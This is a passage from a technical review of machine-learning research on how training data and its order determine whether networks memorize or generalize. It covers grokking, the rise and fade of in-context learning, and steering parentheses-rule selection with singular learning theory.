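$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's training loss is, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex it is. Each predictor's estimated complexity is the compressed size of the code and data it needs, raised to a fitted power. The memorizing predictor has to list all $K$ tasks, so its complexity grows with $K$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly evidence from training builds up.

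Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. Later, the loss term overtakes it and the network memorizes. Setting $\eta=0$ gives the time of the switch:

$$t^*=\left(\frac{\Delta C(K)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(K)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity gap would make the generalizing stage last four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the length of this stage would grow faster than linearly with $K$, and their experiments confirmed it, although the last two points deviated from the predicted curve.

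They tested the formula on three kinds of task: estimating the contents of an urn from draws, linear regression, and a version of Nguyen and Reddy's labeling task. In each setting, they fitted only three numbers to checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula then predicted the networks' outputs very well, including under conditions left out of the fit. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Widening the feed-forward layers led to more memorizing, and the formula captured this only when they fitted a smaller complexity penalty to wider networks. It doesn't explain why width lowers the penalty.

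### Data that would tell the accounts apart

Gautam Reddy is an author of all three papers, and the accounts may describe one process at different levels. But they make different predictions in some experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives a single mixture of the two predictors for each combination of $t$ and $K$. If it applied to individual runs near the threshold, each network would be part memorizer and part generalizer. The race predicts that some seeds will memorize, others will generalize, and few will do both. The average over seeds could look the same either way, so distinguishing the two accounts requires the distribution across many seeds. The two peaks in Nguyen and Reddy's 250 runs favor the race at the lower threshold.

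Reweighting a gradient to slow one circuit doubled Gibson and colleagues' threshold, even though it changes neither predictor's training loss nor the length of its compressed code. The trade-off could match this result if its three constants were fitted again, but then it would not have predicted the shift. A fairer test would fit the constants on ordinary runs and keep them fixed for the runs with the reweighted gradient.

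Presenting the tasks in stages would test the accounts more directly. Suppose two groups of networks see the same sequences from 500 chains, but one group sees all its sequences from 50 of the chains first. The order of evidence doesn't change a strictly Bayesian learner's final beliefs, so both groups should finish with the same mixture. If memorizing and generalizing race instead, the first 50 chains could give memorizing a lead and make the network skip the generalizing stage. Both groups would then train on all 500 chains in random order for a long time. If Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold is right, both would end up memorizing, and the initial order would have affected only how they got there.

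A threshold can also appear without a race between memorizing and generalizing. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved a simplified attention layer exactly for linear regression tasks and found that it switches from memorizing to generalizing as the number of tasks grows. However, they reduced training to a regression with a penalty on large weights, which has one best solution regardless of the order of the examples.

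Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the whole course of training for a similar layer. With weight decay, the network ends at the same weights wherever it starts. Without it, the final weights can depend on the initial ones when training examples are scarce. With 20-dimensional inputs, the layer has 420 weights that affect the answer, so 200 training examples leave at least 220 directions in which the loss is flat. Weights learned in an earlier phase would survive in those directions, as in the two-cue example.

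Neither model has a separate feed-forward part to compete with attention, so a sharp threshold in task diversity is weak evidence for a race. Stronger evidence comes from the split between seeds and the interventions on speed.

### Grokking, and reversing it by cutting the data

In *grokking*, networks move in the opposite direction, from memorizing to generalizing. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of examples generated by simple algorithms. Some networks fitted their training data perfectly while performing at chance on new examples, then reached perfect accuracy on new examples after much more training. Networks with smaller training sets needed more steps to generalize.

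*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay before a network generalizes to two circuits that both fit the training data, one by memorizing and the other by generalizing. Over time, weight decay favors the more *efficient* circuit, meaning the one that can give the correct answer a high score with smaller weights. The memorizing circuit has to store every example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the generalizing circuit does not. Above some critical dataset size, the generalizing circuit is therefore more efficient. Grokking occurs when that circuit also forms more slowly. In a simulation with one stand-in for each circuit, the delay disappeared when both learned at the same speed.

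This theory implies that shrinking the dataset should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until the networks were perfect, then continued training them on only a subset of the sums. The networks went back to memorizing when the subset was below the critical size, and their test accuracy fell almost to zero, but accuracy stayed high when the subset was above that size. As the theory predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. They saw the same sharp transition on other tasks.

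Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. It differs from ordinary forgetting because the second phase contains no new material, only fewer examples of the same rule. It is also a clear case in which the final data matter more than the order, since the networks had fully learned the rule and still lost it after a long phase of training on too little data.

Just above the critical size, starting with the full dataset mainly saves time. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random initial weights on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. Some stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing, and at least six were still partly memorizing at the end. They note that starting from a network that already generalizes and cutting its data is a much faster way to find where training will settle. Their theory is incomplete because it relies on weight decay,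 and grokking can also occur without weight decay.

The direction of the switch depends on which solution has the lower loss in the long run. In modular addition, the memorizing and generalizing circuits both fit the training data perfectly, so weight decay can push the network towards the generalizing one. In Gibson and colleagues' task, memorizing the chains predicts the training data better than generalizing, so a network with enough capacity eventually memorizes.

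Later work has found grokking outside arithmetic. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) cites examples in image classifiers and a link, in polynomial regression, between grokking and the shift from lazy to rich learning. LeDoux found that the effect of data order also depends on the amount of data. With about a quarter of all sums modulo 97 in the training set, both fixed and reshuffled orders led to generalization, and the fixed orders were about 20% faster in a single seed. The large gap described earlier appeared only modulo 9,973, where data were much scarcer.

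In that scarce-data setting, order also seemed to affect the form of the solution. Networks usually solve modular addition with waves of a few frequencies. When LeDoux grouped the examples by the first number's remainder after division by 99, the networks generalized and built their solution around frequency 101, close to 9,973 divided by 99, in every seed tested. Sorting the examples by their answers prevented learning. The grouped order may have changed the mechanism the networks learned, but LeDoux stopped the successful runs as soon as they generalized. Continuing them with shuffled data would show whether the frequency lasts. The shuffled baseline also needs a longer test, because its learning rate had fallen almost to zero by the end, which made late grokking unlikely.

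## Why in-context learning fades, and which training data make it last

Gibson and colleagues' networks went from generalizing to memorizing because memorizing fit their training data better. In-context learning can fade even when copying the answer from the context would solve every training sequence. The evidence comes from a task that Chan and colleagues designed in 2022 to test which properties of the training data lead a transformer to learn to use its context.

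### Data that favor in-context learning

This is the image–label task from the first section, in which the network sees eight labeled images and then labels a final one, the query. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people.

In some sequences, the researchers picked the characters at random. With 1,600 characters, the query's character appears among the eight context images only about 0.5% of the time, so copying from the context almost never helps. In the others, which they call *bursty*, the query's character appeared three times in the context. A second character also appeared three times, so copying the most common label would not work. Natural text is bursty too, since an unusual name that appears once in an article will probably appear again.

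The in-context test relabels two characters as 0 and 1, so guessing scores 50%. Raising the share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. When 90% of sequences were bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same two effects. With more characters, each one appears less often, which slows memorizing. But rarity is only part of the explanation, because the network with 1,600 characters also learned their labels more slowly per exposure.

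In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels, with the choice held constant within a sequence, and when the training data included varied drawings of each character instead of a single image. The varied drawings made the task harder, but they hindered in-weights learning more than in-context learning. Recurrent networks (an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time) with the same number of weights never got above chance on the in-context test, so the data alone are not enough.

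In all these experiments, stronger in-context learning came with weaker in-weights learning. Chan and colleagues got both kinds of learning in one network by making some characters much more common than others. They used a *Zipf distribution*, in which the frequency of the character ranked $x$ is proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With 12,800 characters and $\alpha=1$, the ten most common make up about 29% of the data, while the rarest appears about once in 128,000 draws. The network stored the common characters' labels in its weights and still read new characters' labels from the context. When all characters were equally common ($\alpha=0$), it learned only from the context. It lost the ability to learn from the context when $\alpha$ was much larger. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a Zipf distribution with $\alpha$ close to 1.

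Chan and colleagues measured this balance between steps 400,000 and 500,000. In some of their other runs, in-context learning had already begun to decline by then. The decline made sense when many of the sequences were not bursty, because a model cannot solve those by copying.

### Training for fifty million steps

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 characters for up to 50 million steps. They made every training sequence bursty, so that copying always worked. In-context accuracy was still rising at step 500,000, where the 2022 runs had stopped. It later peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose and the training loss kept falling. They call this decline in in-context learning *transience*. The result comes from two seeds, which behaved alike.

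The earlier runs were too short to show the decline. With 32 sequences per step, each character is the query about once every 50 steps, so the network has trained on each character's label about 10,000 times by step 500,000 and about a million times by step 50 million. But whole sequences almost never repeat, because more than $10^{27}$ are possible and the longest run used about 1.6 billion.

Singh and colleagues then varied the data, the network and the loss:

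| Change | Peak in-context accuracy | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12,800 characters instead of 1,600 | higher | slower |
| 20 images per character instead of 10 | higher | faster |
| 160 images per character instead of 20 | lower | faster |
| Zipf exponent of 1 instead of 0 | reached much later | slower |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | in-context learning never forms | – |
| Longer vectors at each token | higher | slower |
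| More layers | no consistent effect | about the same |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | not the main effect | none during these runs |

The changes to the data in the first five rows at best delayed the decline. Only *L2 regularization*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, seemed to stop it, and in those runs in-weights learning appeared and then faded instead. When the penalty was stronger than 0.0001, the decline returned and the network never learned the labels in its weights either. Singh and colleagues infer that the in-context circuit needs smaller weights than the in-weights one. This would make the in-context circuit more efficient in Varma and colleagues' sense, and weight decay would favor it for the same reason it favors the generalizing circuit in grokking.

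They suspected that in-context and in-weights learning compete for space in the vectors that pass between layers. Longer vectors slowed the decline of in-context learning, but they might have just made the network better at it. To check, the researchers trained networks on data that only one of the two methods could solve. Longer vectors consistently helped the networks that had to use their weights, but not those that had to use the context, which suggests that longer vectors slowed the decline on the original data by reducing competition. Penalizing the feed-forward layers or the image encoder also slowed the decline, but penalizing only the attention layers did not. Other research has found that feed-forward layers store much of what a network memorizes, so this result also suggests competition from in-weights learning.

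### The strategy that replaces it

To see which circuits were involved, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a network with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*). Each sequence had two image–label pairs, showing two different characters, and a query image of one of them. There were 12,800 characters in all.

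The network ended up using a hybrid strategy that the researchers named *context-constrained in-weights learning* (CIWL). Its weights store which label belongs to the query's character, but the network can produce that label only if that label appears somewhere in the context. The table shows how three strategies would answer when the query is character X. In training, X always had the label 24 and Y the label 25.

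| Context | In-context learning | CIWL | Pure in-weights learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X 0, Y 1 | 0 | guesses | 24 |
| A 24, B 7 | guesses | 24 | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| A 3, B 7 | guesses | guesses | 24 |

The fourth row, the *flip test*, shows which strategy dominates because in-context learning and CIWL give opposite answers there. The network first answered 25 and later 24. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, or roughly steps 94,000 to 625,000. In a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the last row reached only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all the labels, while CIWL stayed near perfect.

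CIWL works through the attention heads in the second layer. At the query, they attend to the label that went with the query character in training, whichever image that label now follows, and copy it to the output. When the researchers forced one of these heads to attend to a particular label, the network's answer matched that label almost exactly.

The same second-layer heads had earlier served as induction heads, but the first layer changed. While in-context learning dominated, some first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads, which let the second layer match the query against the image before each label. Later, the first-layer heads at each label attended to the label itself, and the second layer matched the query against the label.

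The researchers tested this by combining weights from different points in the same training run. They paired the first layer from each checkpoint with the second layer from the end of training. For checkpoints after the second-layer circuit had first formed, the combined network behaved almost exactly as the original had at that checkpoint. Freezing the first layer at a checkpoint stopped the shift in strategy, even though the second layer kept changing. This is strong evidence that the first layer determines which strategy the network uses.

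### Why it appears at all

Sharing the second layer also helps in-context learning form. When Singh and colleagues redrew the labels for every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network stayed on a long plateau. But it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a fully trained CIWL network and kept that layer fixed. In-context learning therefore formed more easily on the original data, which did not require it, than on data that did.

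A finished CIWL network had gone through an in-context phase, so its second layer might have kept something from it. To rule this out, the researchers took second layers from a network trained only on sequences that in-context learning cannot solve. Second layers saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still let in-context learning form, but earlier and later ones did not. CIWL does not need in-context learning, since blocking the first layer from attending to the previous token prevented in-context learning but left CIWL's development almost unchanged.

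The paper combines these findings in a small mathematical model. Four vectors stand for parts of the network. In-context learning needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and CIWL needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. Stars mark the correct values:

$$\mathcal L=\big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

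The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are in place. Both strategies share $b$ and $c$, which represent the second layer. The loss multiplies the two strategies' errors, so either strategy can lower it. The constant $\mu$ is an error that in-context learning can never remove, and $\alpha$ penalizes the network for having $a$ and $d$ at once, since the first layer cannot easily do both jobs. In the simulations, $d$ had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20 each, which made CIWL slower to learn.

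A simplified version shows why in-context learning fades. Suppose that the shared parts are already correct, and that $a$ and $d$ are single numbers whose correct value is 1. Then

$$\mathcal L=\big((1-a)^2+\mu\big)(1-d)^2+\alpha a^2d^2.$$

Let $\mu=\alpha=0.1$, the values used in the paper.

1. In-context learning forms first, so $a=1$ and $d=0$. The loss is 0.1.
2. Increasing $d$ lowers the loss, which with $a=1$ is lowest at $d=0.5$.
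3. As $d$ grows, errors in $a$ matter less because the factor $(1-d)^2$ shrinks. The last term now pushes $a$ down.
4. As $a$ falls, the penalty on $d$ weakens and $d$ grows further. Training ends at $a=0$ and $d=1$, where the loss is zero.

If $\mu=0$, the loss is zero after the first step and in-context learning stays. A small $\mu$ may not be enough to remove it. For example, with $\mu=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the simplified model settles close to $a=1$ and $d=0.09$. The full vector model reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in most of the 12 seeds, but in some it never left the initial plateau.

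### Data that make it last

Under the model, in-context learning should last if the training data remove its disadvantage. In-context learning has to match the query to another person's drawing of the same character, whereas CIWL matches the query to a label that always looks the same. The researchers therefore made the matching context image identical to the query. Each character still had 20 different drawings across the dataset, so CIWL's task was unchanged.

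With these data, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023, although the comparison run, which used different drawings, had not fully lost in-context learning by the time training stopped. Identical images make copying easier throughout training, so using them changes the content of the data but not their order. The results also show that in-context learning can last even when the network could solve the data another way.

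Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found that in-context learning can fade even in a model without circuits. They used *kernel regression*, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and cannot learn new internal features. Each input held several examples of a linear relationship between $x$ and $y$, drawn from a limited set of relationships, and the model had to predict a new $y$. As the number of training examples grew, the model first learned the average relationship, then a good approximation to the general method for inferring any relationship from examples, and finally the particular relationships in its training set. The general method is close to a simplified version of the memorizing solution, so the model reaches it on the way to memorizing.

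Turnbull and Simon ran the model on up to 50,000 examples and used theory to extend the curves to $10^{12}$. The stages therefore follow the amount of data, and this kind of model gives the same answer regardless of the order of the examples. In experiments with transformers, they kept the number of tasks fixed but removed the statistical details of the task set beyond its average and spread, which substantially delayed memorization. They conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how closely the tasks resemble a normal distribution.

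Their account and the shared-circuit one may both be right, since they cover different tasks. In the regression task, memorizing predicts the training data better than the general method. In the image task, both strategies reach high accuracy, and in-context learning is only slightly worse. The kinetic race described in the previous section is another reason in-context learning can come first.

### Skewed words and reset embeddings

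Networks can also lose the ability to use context to interpret words they have never seen. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) calls this ability *structural* in-context learning. For example, a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing either word. To test language models for this ability, the researchers replaced a word's *embedding*, the vector the network stores for it, with random numbers. They call in-context learning with familiar words, the ordinary case, *conditional*.

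MultiBERTs is a set of public language models trained to fill in missing words. In checkpoints saved early in training, a classifier could tell from the models' internal vectors whether a random word stood in the noun or the adjective position. By the end of training, its accuracy had fallen to chance. Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next word, learned to complete simple syllogisms containing an unseen word, then lost that ability while it kept improving on familiar ones.

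To control the data, Anand and colleagues built an artificial language of 10,000 words in which 10% could be either a noun or an adjective. Memorizing each word's part of speech could reach at most 95% accuracy, while reading it from the sentence could reach 100%. They changed the data in two ways:

- **Word frequencies:** a more skewed distribution pushed the network towards memorizing common words and using the context for rare ones. At a Zipf exponent of 1.5, it eventually failed on rare words altogether, although its overall accuracy stayed high because it seldom met them.
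- **Ambiguity:** with 1% ambiguous words, the network mostly memorized the others. With 50%, it used the context even for words that were not ambiguous.

These changes affected how much the network used context for familiar words, but structural in-context learning vanished in every case. Anand and colleagues then changed the weights instead of the data. They used *active forgetting*, a technique from earlier research on adapting models to new languages, which replaces all the embeddings with new random ones at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps. Because the network keeps losing the information stored in its embeddings, it has to use the context. Active forgetting gave nearly perfect accuracy on unseen words at every level of skew, but it also kept the network from storing anything useful in its embeddings.

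*Temporary forgetting* stops the resets after a set number of steps, and training then continues normally. Networks trained this way memorized common words and still handled unseen ones. L2 regularization, which had preserved in-context learning in the 2023 experiments, did not preserve the structural kind. A likely reason is that ordinary training moves the embeddings of nouns and adjectives into separate clusters, far from random embeddings, so an unseen word's embedding is unlike those the later layers have learned to process. With temporary forgetting, the embeddings of rare words stayed close to random ones.

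A related method also worked on GPT-2, an older language model that was already trained. Anand and colleagues trained it for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, at each step replacing about 10% of the words' embeddings with random ones and then restoring the originals. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen word rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 93.3% to 92.3%.

The runs with and without temporary forgetting used the same kind of data throughout, yet they ended with different ways of handling rare words. This looks like an effect of data order on mechanism, but the resets caused it. It is less clear whether the difference lasts. Resets that stopped too soon preserved in-context learning on rare words only some of the time, and Anand and colleagues report training times in the tens of thousands of steps, far short of the 50 million used in 2023.

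### Early data and lasting mechanisms

In an experiment close to a curriculum, Singh and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on sequences that only CIWL could solve, then switched it to the standard data, where both strategies work. In-context learning appeared and then faded if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched late. The network ended with CIWL either way, so the early data affected which strategies it passed through but not the final one.

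If training began with identical images and later switched to varied drawings, the simplified loss would have $\mu=0$ in the first stage, which would leave the network at $a=1$ and $d=0$. The varied drawings would then raise $\mu$ to 0.1, and the four steps above would follow. The simplified loss therefore predicts that a curriculum beginning with data favorable to in-context learning would produce it sooner but not keep it.

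In the opposite order, training on the varied drawings first leaves the network at $a=0$ and $d=1$. Switching to identical images sets $\mu$ to zero, but the loss is already zero, so nothing changes. A network that had seen only identical images would end at $a=1$ and $d=0$. The two networks would finish on the same data but use different strategies, which would be a mechanism effect. This is only a prediction from a very small model and needs testing in transformers.

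The training loss kept falling while in-context learning disappeared, so a long final phase is informative only if researchers keep testing for the mechanism. The choice of test matters too. In some shorter runs with 12,800 characters, Singh and colleagues saw no decline on the standard in-context test, but accuracy on a flip test was already falling. The flip test detects the change earlier because the two strategies give different answers on it. If researchers can write down the ideal predictions of both strategies, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, they can also measure which strategy the network's outputs are closer to at each checkpoint.

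A decline may be temporary. When the 2025 team added feed-forward layers to their small network and trained it on 12,800 characters with only five drawings each, in-context learning faded and later returned. In large language models, one induction head can also replace another while the overall ability remains, so researchers need to track the heads and the ability separately.

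## Choosing between two rules that fit the same data

Singh and colleagues' networks all moved from one strategy to another, although both strategies solved the training data. In the parentheses task from the first section, different runs on the same data end with different rules, so researchers can count how many runs end with each rule and test what changes those counts.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses. The counting rule accepts a string of length $n$ if $o(n)=c(n)$, where $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols. The matching rule also requires $o(j)\ge c(j)$ at every position $j$. The training set contained only strings on which the two rules agree.

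| String | Counting rule | Matching rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | training |
| `))()` | reject | reject | training |
| `())(` | accept | reject | out-of-distribution test only |

In the last string, the number of opening minus closing parentheses runs 1, 0, −1, 0. It ends at zero, which satisfies the counting rule, but it drops below zero at the third symbol, which breaks the matching rule. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test consists of 1,000 strings of this kind, and the network should reject all of them, so it scores 100% if it follows the matching rule and 0% if it follows the counting rule.

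### How 270 runs divided

Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, including zero. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, using five sets of initial weights and three shuffles of the data. All 270 networks correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of the same kind as the training data, but their out-of-distribution scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

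| Layers | Runs | Exactly 0% on the OOD test | At least 90% | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 72 |

Only three networks rejected every test string. Most two-layer networks leaned towards the matching rule but didn't apply it perfectly, and only 2% scored below 20%. The three-layer networks varied most.

Eighteen of the one-layer networks scored about 55% and gave nearly identical answers to individual strings. They accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis. This rule would wrongly accept half of the training strings that should be rejected, so the networks must have used something better on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to override it on the training strings but not on unfamiliar ones. All 18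 were trained without weight decay, and every one-layer network trained with it learned the counting rule.

Weight decay also pushed three-layer networks towards counting, but it pushed two-layer networks towards matching. Apparently no single rule is simplest for every transformer. The number of attention heads made no significant difference. The recurrent networks that Li and colleagues trained for comparison all scored above 60%.

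Every network saw the same 200,000 distinct strings five times, and the shuffle seed changed only their order within each pass. Li and colleagues compared networks that differed only in the shuffle, then networks that differed only in their initial weights. The two factors had similar effects. Differences of at least ten percentage points on the OOD test were common, and the largest exceeded 90 points. For some initial weights, changing the order of the strings was enough to switch a network from nearly pure counting to nearly pure matching.

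*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports a similar split in networks trained on images. The networks all started from the same pretrained weights, so the five seeds changed only how the training images were batched. In the two settings that generalized best, most seeds did well on three out-of-distribution tests, but one seed in one setting and two in the other did much worse on all three. Five seeds are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the initial weights cannot explain the gap.

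Neither result shows why a given order favored one rule. A random shuffle has no pattern that a researcher could reuse. To get a particular rule, a researcher needs a way to predict which training examples favor it, and Wang and Murfet propose one in *Patterning*.

### A measure of a solution's complexity

Their method comes from *singular learning theory*, which describes an idealized Bayesian learner. Gradient descent ends with one setting of the weights, but a Bayesian learner gives every setting $w$ a probability, called the *posterior*. After $n$ examples with average loss $L_n(w)$, the posterior is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $\varphi$ is the probability before any data. The probability of a solution is the total over all the weight settings near it, so when two valleys of the loss are equally deep, the one with a larger volume of low-loss weights gets the higher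 probability.

The *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$, measures that room. It describes how quickly the region of weights near a solution with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\epsilon$ decreases. For small $\epsilon$, halving $\epsilon$ leaves a fraction $2^{-\lambda}$ of the region's volume. If the loss is $w^2$, the region's width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ shrinks it by a factor of $2^{1/2}$ and $\lambda=1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, $\lambda=1/4$. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A solution with a low $\lambda$ is simple in the sense that training can leave many of its weights loosely specified.

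For two solutions A and B, the log-odds of the posterior are approximately

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\approx n\,(L_B-L_A)+(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)\log n.$$

Both parentheses rules fit the training data perfectly, so the first term is zero and the simpler solution is more probable. With $n=10{,}000$, a difference of 0.5 in $\lambda$ gives odds of about 100 to 1 in its favor, ignoring smaller terms.

To estimate $\lambda$ for a trained network with weights $w^*$, researchers run gradient descent with added noise from $w^*$ while a weak pull keeps the weights nearby. They then record how far the loss rises on average:

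$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss. On the toy losses $w^2$ and $w^4$, this gives 1/2 and 1/4 again if the pull is negligible.

### Working backwards to the data

Changing the training data changes the shape of each valley and therefore its $\lambda$. Suppose that a researcher gives one string $x$ slightly more weight, so that the loss becomes $L+h(\ell_x-L)$, where $\ell_x$ is the loss on that string and $h$ is small. The *susceptibility* $\chi_x$ is the resulting rate of change in a quantity $\phi$ averaged over the posterior. Differentiating the average gives a covariance:

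$$\chi_x=\frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle=-\text{Cov}(\phi,\;\ell_x-L).$$

Here $\phi$ is the rise in loss near a solution, the same quantity that gives $\hat\lambda$. If the loss on $x$ tends to fall when $\phi$ rises as sampling noise moves the weights, the susceptibility is positive, and more copies of $x$ should make the solution more complex. The researcher can record the loss on many strings in one sampling run, so they don't need to retrain the network for each one.

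Wang and Murfet measure the susceptibilities separately at a network that uses the matching rule and at one that uses the counting rule. This gives a matrix $\chi$ with two rows and a column for each string. If the vector $dh$ lists small changes in the strings' weights and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the two solutions' complexity, then

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh.$$

Patterning solves this equation for $dh$, given the desired $d\mu$. Many choices of $dh$ would work, since there are far more strings than solutions, and the *pseudoinverse* $\chi^\dagger$ selects the smallest:

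$$dh=\chi^\dagger\,d\mu.$$

To favor the matching rule, $d\mu$ should lower that rule's complexity by some amount $\varepsilon$ and raise the counting rule's by the same amount. If the matching ("nested") row $\chi^N$ and the counting ("equal-count") row $\chi^{EQ}$ have equal norms, the solution for $d\mu$ is proportional to the *susceptibility gap*, $\chi^{EQ}-\chi^N$.

For three strings with $\chi^N=(2,0,1)$ and $\chi^{EQ}=(0,2,1)$, the solution is $dh=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)\,\varepsilon$. The first string makes the matching rule more complex and loses weight, while the second makes the counting rule more complex and gains weight. The third affects both rules equally, so its weight stays the same. Multiplying back gives $\chi^N\cdot dh=-\varepsilon$ and $\chi^{EQ}\cdot dh=\varepsilon$, which confirms the solution.

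### Retraining on the modified data

Wang and Murfet did not apply these weights string by string. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, then compared the three networks with the highest OOD scores (about 91%) with the three lowest (11% or less). They inspected the strings with the most extreme gaps, described what those strings had in common and generated more of them. This produced two types, both of which either rule rejects:

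- "Almost nested" strings would be correctly matched without two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. They had higher susceptibility in the matching networks, so adding them should favor counting.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more of one symbol than of the other, and their running count spends at least as much time below zero as above it, as in `))()`. The prediction was that adding these would favor matching.

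For each type, they made a copy of the training set and replaced randomly chosen rejected strings with examples of that type. Then they trained 100 new networks on each of the three data sets, using ten sets of initial weights and ten shuffles.

| | Original data | "Almost nested" added | "Almost equal" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings added | none | 2 copies of 18,300 | 4 copies of 19,000 |
| Change in complexity of matching solutions | – | large rise | large fall |
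| Change in complexity of counting solutions | – | almost none | smaller fall |
| Mean OOD accuracy of 100 new networks | 0.310 | 0.004 | 0.497 |

With "almost nested" strings added, all 100 networks learned the counting rule. The true share of matching networks is probably below 3%, since a 3% share would leave only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 independent runs. The complexity measurements also changed as predicted.

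The other intervention, which used "almost equal" strings, also shifted the odds in the intended direction. The strings were meant to make the counting solution more complex, but both solutions became simpler, the matching one more so. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a calculation that assumes tiny changes. The way they chose the strings may also have contributed. They ranked strings by the difference between the two susceptibilities, and a string can score highly either by complicating the counting solution or by simplifying the matching one. The ranking doesn't explain why the counting solution became simpler too.

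A mean of 0.497 does not imply that half the networks learned each rule. If every network scored either 0 or 0.9, the share scoring 0.9 would have risen from 34% to 55%, but the same mean could come from many networks with middling scores.

### Whether gradient descent follows the posterior

Using complexity to predict training outcomes assumes that gradient descent favors the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis and count their results as evidence for it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, although other researchers have derived small-batch gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule.

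*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the weights late in training as particles diffusing through a porous material. Under assumptions that include large batches, the distribution the weights settle into locally is an altered version of the posterior that depends on which regions gradient descent can reach. A simple solution that is hard to reach could therefore turn up less often than expected from its $\lambda$. This may matter for parentheses, because Li and colleagues found that networks generally settled on the counting rule sooner than on the matching rule. A run of fixed length could favor counting for that reason alone.

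The transient generalization described in earlier sections provides some direct support. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observed it in transformers trained on linear regression tasks, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. According to the summary in *You Are What You Eat* (2025), the general solution had a lower estimated $\lambda$ than the memorizing one that replaced it. The log-odds formula predicts this order because the loss term eventually outweighs the complexity term, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off. But the formula is about the number of examples, so applying it here also assumes that training steps can be treated as examples.

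The results on shuffles are harder to reconcile with the theory, because the order of the evidence doesn't affect a Bayesian learner's final beliefs. At best, each run is like a random draw from the posterior, and the theory predicts only the proportion of runs that reach each solution. Those proportions are also hard to explain, because with $n=200{,}000$, a difference of 0.5 in $\lambda$ would give odds of about 450 to 1, but substantial numbers of networks trained on the original data learned each solution. Either the two solutions are almost equally complex, or the smaller terms in the formula matter a great deal, or the runs stop well before they resemble draws from the posterior.

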